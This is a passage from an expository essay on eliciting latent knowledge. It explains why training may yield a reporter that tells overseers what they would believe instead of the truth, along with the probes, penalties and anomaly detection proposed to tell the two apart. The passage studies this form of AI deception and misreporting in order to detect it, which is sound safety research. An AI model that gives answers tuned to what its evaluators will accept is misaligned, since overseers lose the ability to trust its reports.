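The number of candidates matters much less than how often they disagree. Going from eight candidates to a million multiplies the number of answers needed by about three and a half, while going from 10% disagreement to 1% multiplies it by about ten. Even with Roger's 20 bits, a manageable number of answers would be enough if the candidates often disagreed. Farquhar and colleagues raise the hard case, a simulated agent that is almost identical to the model but wrong about the point in question. If it were wrong on one question in a million, excluding it would take answers to about three million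 randomly chosen questions.

Designers need fewer labels if they verify answers only to questions on which the candidates disagree. One such question decides between two candidates, and three can decide between eight if each splits the remaining candidates in half. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) built a method of this kind in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could recognise either the animal or the background. Their network learns several classifiers that all fit the labels but make nearly independent predictions on unlabelled photographs. The designer then labels the photographs on which the classifiers disagree most, such as one of a cow in the desert. When the misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, this method did better with four extra labels than two standard methods did with 128.

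Anyone can label a picture of a cow in the desert, but when a model and people disagree about a hard question, the only label available at the time is human belief. Designers then have to wait until events show which answer was right. Making the candidates nearly independent also has the same drawback as Burns's search, because truth and human belief usually agree.

The calculation assumed that one candidate is always right, but a direct translator repeats the model's mistakes. Suppose the model is right on 80% of the yes-no questions where it disagrees with people. If we check the answers to five of these questions and choose the feature that gets most of them right, we would choose the wrong feature about 6% of the time. With seven questions, this falls to about 3%. If people were right more often than the model on these questions, verified answers would favour the human-belief feature.

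### Which questions get settled

Questions on which people were wrong are the most useful, but they can quickly lose their value. In 1769, Leonhard Euler proposed a conjecture which implies that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966, a computer search found a counterexample:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

A mathematician in 1965 might well have believed the conjecture. Today, the counterexample is probably in a model's training data, and the mathematicians whose answers the model would predict have probably read it too. The features for truth and predicted human belief therefore both give the correct answer. A question can usually separate them only if it is settled after the model's training data ends.

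A test made up only of yes-no questions that people got wrong would also be misleading, because a feature that always reversed popular opinion would get a perfect score. Designers need to include questions that people got right, which this feature would get wrong.

The more serious difficulty is that people can settle only some questions. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and is always right about the training examples. A model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say, and either prediction would fit the labels perfectly. A single later failure in code the engineer had approved could separate the two. But it would not separate correctness from what the engineer would say after seeing the code run, because seeing the failure would change the engineer's mind.

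More generally, a feature that predicts what people will conclude once the evidence is in matches every verified answer, since those answers are the conclusions people reached. So d is zero on the verified questions, and (1 − 0)ⁿ equals 1 however large n is. The feature differs from truth only on questions that people never settle or settle wrongly, such as whether a thief took the diamond from the SmartVault without leaving any trace. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies systems that learn the wrong goal, has similar requirements for its own method. Training must be able to reach situations where the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, and the reward there must favour the right one.

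A milder version of the problem arises when the verified questions are easier than the ones that matter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth probes generalise much less well when a statement takes even a few more steps of computation to check. Generalisation also depends on the type of question. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth. Each probe worked well on the other kinds, but the same probes scored only about 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5, at detecting when a model had changed its answer to match a user's belief. These cases are close to the ones that matter here, because the model's first answer differs from a person's belief.

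A probe trained on all the types of data together did well on all of them, so the model had the information and the failure came from the choice of examples. Ying and colleagues also found several perpendicular directions that each worked across all the types, and others that worked for only one. If the few verified answers are all of one type, we could end up choosing a direction that works only for that type.

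Canavan and colleagues tested a plan similar to Burns's, using answers to easy questions instead of verified answers to hard ones. They took 128 or 256 candidate probes and gave more weight to those that did well on simple comparisons of numbers. A probe that scored 0.9 on the easy questions got about 20 times the weight of one that scored 0.6. They also trained single probes using both the CCS loss and labels for easy questions. Both approaches sometimes helped, but neither was reliable when another feature was more prominent than truth.

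Easy labels did help detect malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe. With a 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on number comparisons scored 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same approach scored 0.67. Known answers from an unrelated subject can therefore sometimes pick out a useful signal, but designers who could not check the hard cases would have no direct way to tell whether their probe was closer to the 0.87 or the 0.67 result.

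## When behaviour cannot decide: simplicity, speed and internal evidence

A reporter that predicts what people will conclude matches every answer that people have verified. Favouring an honest reporter therefore requires something besides its answers, such as its simplicity, its speed or which parts of the model's computation it uses. Friedl and colleagues work out exactly what answers alone can guarantee.

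### Honest answers and truthful answers

Their proofs use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows from causes to effects. Each node is a chance variable, a decision or a reward. Arrows into a decision come from whatever the decision-maker can observe.

One of their diagrams shows the earlier example of the engineer who labels computer code. Y is whether the code is correct, D is the model's answer and E is the engineer's verdict. The reward U is 1 if D equals E and 0 otherwise. An arrow runs from Y to E for easy code, because the engineer can tell whether it works, but not for code with very subtle faults. Correctness can affect the reward only through the engineer's verdict, so without that arrow it has no effect on the reward.

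An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of Y. It is honest if it is the value to which the model assigns the highest probability, given its observations. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two football referees whose calls are honest but not truthful. One trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their wrong calls. The other wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and overrules a correct call.

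Rewarding true answers still encourages honesty, because a model that doesn't know the answer maximises its expected reward by giving its best guess. Honesty and truthfulness coincide if the model's observations settle the answer and the model is capable enough. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent that acts almost optimally under every change in its environment must have almost correct probabilities. Once the errors in these probabilities are smaller than one half, the agent always gives the true value the highest probability.

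### What imperfect and perfect feedback can produce

Suppose a piece of code fails only on very large numbers. The model assigns a 90% probability to the code being faulty, but an 80% probability to the engineer passing it. The dishonest answer, "correct", therefore has an expected reward of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the honest answer, "faulty".

Theorem 5.1 generalises this example. An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given what the model observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. If such mistakes occur in training, every agent that is optimal under all the training conditions is an evaluation simulator, a more general term for a human simulator. Random errors do not have this effect. If the engineer mislabels 5% of the code unpredictably, the correct answer still earns the reward 95% of the time.

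The theorem covers only agents that are exactly optimal. If the engineer makes a predictable mistake on one piece of code in a thousand, an honest agent loses at most 0.001 in average reward, which some other preference for honesty could outweigh. Christiano and colleagues consider this trade-off and suggest that developers might need labels with an error rate as low as one in a billion. But if training would otherwise favour the direct translator, it would produce the simulator only because of a few wrong labels. Developers could look for labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter and recheck or discard them.

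Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. Rewarding the most probable truth and rewarding agreement with the engineer then lead to the same optimal answers throughout training. A simulator, which always tries to match the engineer, therefore earns as much reward as an honest agent until the conditions change. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that are optimal in training, it may produce the simulator.

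"Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. The theorem shows the developers cannot rule out the simulator, but it doesn't estimate how likely the simulator is. Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, which is broader than the formal statement. A procedure that scores only answers can still tend to find one kind of solution, because of the network's structure and the way training adjusts it.

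The proofs also assume that the agent and the world share the same variables, that the agent is never wrong about its own observations, and that each question clearly refers to one variable. Some also assume that the agent's answer affects only its reward. The assumption of shared variables removes the main difficulty in the SmartVault, where the direct translator has to convert the predictor's variables into the owners'. The risk of getting a simulator therefore remains even when honest answers need no translation.

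Label-free agreement objectives have no evaluator, so Theorem 5.1 does not apply to them directly. They can have a similar problem, because designers judge which transformations preserve truth. If the designers are wrong, an agreement loss can penalise truth more than predicted human belief, as the arithmetic for transformed statements showed.

The reasoning behind Theorem 5.2 carries over because truth and idealised human belief both have zero agreement loss, so a method with no other preference may find either. The link between capability and accurate beliefs does not carry over, since a probe that outputs the same number for every statement agrees across rewordings without containing any information about the world. Probes also have some preference, because a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, can find only features that the model stores in that form.

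### Penalising complexity

Christiano and colleagues try to separate the translator from the simulator by adding a penalty to the training loss. If both answer the training questions equally well, training selects for the one with the lower penalty.

One candidate is a penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. A simulator has to contain the person's whole model of the world, including how its parts relate, whereas a translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. Developers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need very few concepts, while the simulator might still need most of the person's model.

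The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on the person's model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, but the translator may become more complex without any obvious limit. If the predictor represents the world as fields, a translator may have to identify atoms, then molecules, then solid objects before it can count the people in a room.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and explain the changing counts with objects such as "a thing of size 5 that moves diagonally". A translator needs the object's exact pattern of cells to report whether it is present.

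This object is a glider, which fits in a 3-by-3 square of cells, so nine bits can record it. A pattern that fills a 1,000-by-1,000 square could take up to a million bits, while the person's rule "it moves diagonally" stays about as short. With large enough objects, the simulator is simpler. The example does not show that real models are like this, and its source notes that the physical world has only finite complexity.

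### Penalising computation

A penalty on computation time might work better. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the video, while the translator can reuse the predictor's inferences and may only have to look up the answer.

Looking things up can also be slow. Suppose the simulator takes a billion steps per question and the translator has to read one in every thousand of the predictor's variables. If the predictor has 100 billion variables, the translator takes 100 million steps and is ten times faster than the simulator. If it has the 10 trillion variables that Christiano and colleagues imagine, the translator takes 10 billion steps and is ten times slower.

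This assumes that the simulator's inference takes a fixed amount of computation, but good inference can be extremely hard. For example, nobody can work out the contents of a well-encrypted message just by looking at it. The simulator could need more and more computation to keep improving, while the translator can use what the predictor has already inferred. This advantage matters only if the training questions include inferences that are hard for the simulator but easy for the translator, and encrypted messages may be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues had no method for generating suitable questions, but they considered this counterexample much weaker than the earlier ones and could not rule out a data set that would make the penalty work.

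Another proposal is to penalise reporters that rely on variables the predictor computes late. The penalty would count all the computation needed to produce the variables a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. The simulator needs the predicted video, which is computed last, while the translator can use earlier variables that describe the diamond itself.

Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and much later the screen tears. The translator can answer "stolen" once the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will tear, because that determines what the owners will believe.

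A different robber reverses the order. This robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and later decides whether to steal the real one. The predictor can compute that the owners will believe the diamond is safe before it can compute whether it is. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it computes either that the diamond will be safe or that the owners will believe it is. This shortcut never causes an error in training, where people's beliefs are correct, so the penalty can favour it.

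Other penalties have similar counterexamples. The first in the table comes from Christiano and colleagues, and the rest come from the contest entries that the Alignment Research Center reviewed.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour translation | How simulation could still win |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter that works with many different predictors | A simulator works with any predictor that represents video in the same way | The simulator checks which predictor it has and talks nonsense with any other |
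| A reporter that other networks can adapt to predict human behaviour | A simulator contains a model of a person | A scrambled simulator gives the same answers but is too hard to adapt |
| Reading many of the predictor's activations | A translator may need only a few facts about the diamond | Fewer activations may settle what a person will believe than what is true |
| Large changes to the reporter as the predictor grows | Translation may be simplest at first, and then need only small updates | The predictor adds a second way of forecasting, and simulating people is the simplest way to cover it |
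| Passing the reporter a summary that reveals the video | A translator may not need the video | The summary contains only what a person would conclude from it |

The counterexample to the summary might take too much computation, because the most direct way to build such a summary is to consider every possible world. These counterexamples all describe predictors for which a penalty would fail, and none measures how hard translation is in an existing language model. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that ELK is solvable even in the worst case.

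### How simply models represent truth

If a model stored the truth of a statement as a single direction in its activations, translation would take little computation, because one weighted sum would recover that truth. Christiano made this point in reply to the post in which Burns proposed listing a model's truth-like features. With truth stored this way, honest answering would be much simpler than calculating a convincing answer, whether or not the training used labels. Christiano therefore thought the core question was how simply models represent truth, rather than whether a method is supervised.

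Christiano gave better than even odds that reporting the truth will be simpler than giving whatever answer minimises the training loss, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns gave 75–80% to a different claim, that very capable models will represent truth internally. Most of that probability came from cases in which developers would first have to change the prompt or the training slightly.

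They also disagreed about models that have learned things people don't know. Burns expected such models to represent truth much as current models represent sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. It was less clear to Christiano why the truth of sentences would be easy to read from them. A program trained only to play Go may have learned a lot about which positions win, but its training never required it to connect that information to sentences.

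CCS's results provide little evidence about the disagreement. Christiano found it unsurprising that a model would clearly represent something close to the answer it is about to give. Even the higher accuracy of probes trained on labels is hard to interpret, since a probe also learns from the labels how the task defines a correct answer.

A larger problem is that simplicity may not favour truth over predicted human belief. Christiano's argument compares reading the truth with calculating an answer that looks true. But a language model may already have calculated what people would believe, in order to predict text, and a probe can read that result too. In a model with 8,192 activations per layer, linear probes for truth and for predicted belief each have 8,192 weights and a constant. The study of role-playing models found separate directions for present-day truth and for falsehoods that people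 once believed, so models can store both in this simple form.

Christiano expected stricter consistency checks to rule out truth-like features other than a very simple representation of truth. These checks could rule out a prediction of people's raw, inconsistent answers, but not a prediction of coherent human belief. Simplicity would help to choose between truth and coherent human belief only if models stored truth in the simpler form, which could vary between models and subjects.

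Another commenter objected that a probe that depends on incidental features of a network would not withstand optimisation. If the SmartVault searched a million plans for the one the probe rated safest, it might find a dangerous plan that the probe wrongly rated as safe. Burns agreed that the method as described had this weakness, but thought it could still give people something like a trustworthy advisor on questions beyond their own knowledge.

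### Why a reporter's answers are consistent

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about evidence of why a model's answers are consistent. A translator and a simulator may both give consistent answers. The translator does so because it exposes structure that the predictor already uses, while the simulator does so largely because it searches for a consistent story that explains the video.

For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. A predictor might represent the diamond's presence at each time with a separate neuron, and link the two with a large weight. A reporter that read these neurons would give consistent answers because of that link. A simulator would give the same answers even without the link, because the person it simulates assumes that diamonds stay where they are.

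A "reason" here is a way to verify, without running the model on many inputs, that the answers will be consistent. The weight between the two neurons gives a short reason. Training could look for a reporter together with a reason, and prefer reasons that are simple or depend mostly on the predictor. This would be hard to cheat, because if a reporter looked consistent by reasoning about the checks, that would show up in the reason.

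A third option is to treat the reason as evidence. Suppose the odds are a million to one against a candidate reporter being a correct translation. Researchers find eight regularities in its answers, each ten times as likely to follow from the predictor's structure if the reporter is a correct translation as if it is arbitrary. If the regularities are independent, they multiply the odds by 10⁸, to 100 to 1 in favour. A simulator's inference machinery would produce the same regularities with almost any predictor, so finding them would hardly change the odds. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the proposal was vague, and they had no definition of a reason.

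### Checking for the normal reason

By November 2022, the idea had developed into mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces a familiar output in an unfamiliar way. The Alignment Research Center starts with situations where the diamond appears safe and is safe. It then looks for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why the predicted video keeps showing a diamond. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also leads to a video of a diamond, the method checks whether that explanation still applies.

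If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video looks the same but the atoms have changed. Even a replica with every atom in the right place would fail the check. A diamond normally looks the same from one moment to the next because small disturbances do not dislodge its atoms, but here it looks the same because someone replaced them all with a copy. This approach does not have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, but it needs a set of examples without tampering that people judge correctly.

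*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about the same programme, explains that the method does not simply look for unusual activations because the relevant feature might be a combination of activations, such as the product of three. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1, and their product is 1 in every normal case. The four combinations that meet this condition are equally common. On a new input, the activations are 1, 1 and −1. Each value and each pair of values is ordinary, but the product is −1. A detector would flag this input only if the explanation of the model's normal behaviour had identified the product as important.

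Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the plan into three problems: defining an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviour, and checking whether a new case fits an explanation. It calls the second problem the main technical risk, because there is no simple, intuitive account of why finding explanations should be feasible.

Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described anomaly detection as the most promising way to tell mechanisms apart. ARC's later, more personal overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports that ARC has mostly set this work aside for now. Nobody has turned the approach into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many of the author's colleagues remain optimistic.

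The newer programme tries to estimate from a model's weights how often it would behave catastrophically, without waiting for examples. But a finished network could be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from its weights than from its behaviour, like the scrambled simulator in the table. The Alignment Research Center therefore plans to watch structure form during training. The estimate also needs a mathematical definition of good behaviour, and the centre has spent little time on one recently. For a reporter, that definition would have to distinguish telling people the truth from telling them what they would believe, so a good estimator alone would not solve the problem.

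### Reading a model's beliefs

Researchers could also look for a belief inside the model without training a reporter. In the simplest case, one neuron records whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano and colleagues worried about finding a neuron that means "the human thinks there is a diamond" instead, but thought its relationships to other neurons might distinguish it. For example, changing a neuron for the diamond's location should change the predictor's forecast of what a thief would find on the pedestal, while changing a neuron for the owners' opinion should change its forecast of what they will say. This test is harder when a human concept corresponds to a complicated combination of activations, because researchers may then read into the network whatever structure they are looking for.

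*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many of its outputs, then tests how well a single stated probability summarises that belief. In the best models, the stated probability has over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. In weak models, it is a much poorer summary, and the inferred belief is less coherently related to the model's behaviour.

Such a test can expose some dishonest reports. If a model says a bridge is 90% likely to hold but plans routes as if it were only 20% likely, its report does not match the belief that guides its choices. But the test uses outputs rather than activations, and a model that based both its reports and its choices on predicted human belief would also pass.

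*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor with one question syntax for whether a statement is a fact and another for whether somebody would say it. The predictor must also name the hidden causes behind its conclusions and give them consistent probabilities. Training penalises a plausible explanation that does not support its conclusion.

Separate syntax lets the model express a difference between truth and human opinion. It does not ensure that answers in the factual syntax match the truth where people cannot check them, since a coherent person's beliefs would also satisfy the consistency requirement. By its own account, the proposal does not fully resolve ELK, and Friedl and colleagues say their theorems also apply to predictors that are not agents.

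Another approach trains a language model to explain activations in words. Karvonen and colleagues introduced such models, called activation oracles, in 2025, and Friedl and colleagues cite them among the methods for predicting a model's beliefs. An activation oracle is a kind of reporter, so it could learn to describe either what the model believes or what the model expects people to believe. The activations give it access to both, so its training has to determine which one it reports.

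A decisive test would use a model that has learned something people get wrong and can predict their mistake. Researchers would need to know both the model's belief and the human one in advance, then check that a method returns the model's belief for questions about the world and the human belief for questions about what people think. Friedl and colleagues call for tests on models with deliberately hidden knowledge, and such models could be built to meet these conditions. The quirky models and the role-playing study come close, but neither could separate a model's own belief from what well-informed people believe today.
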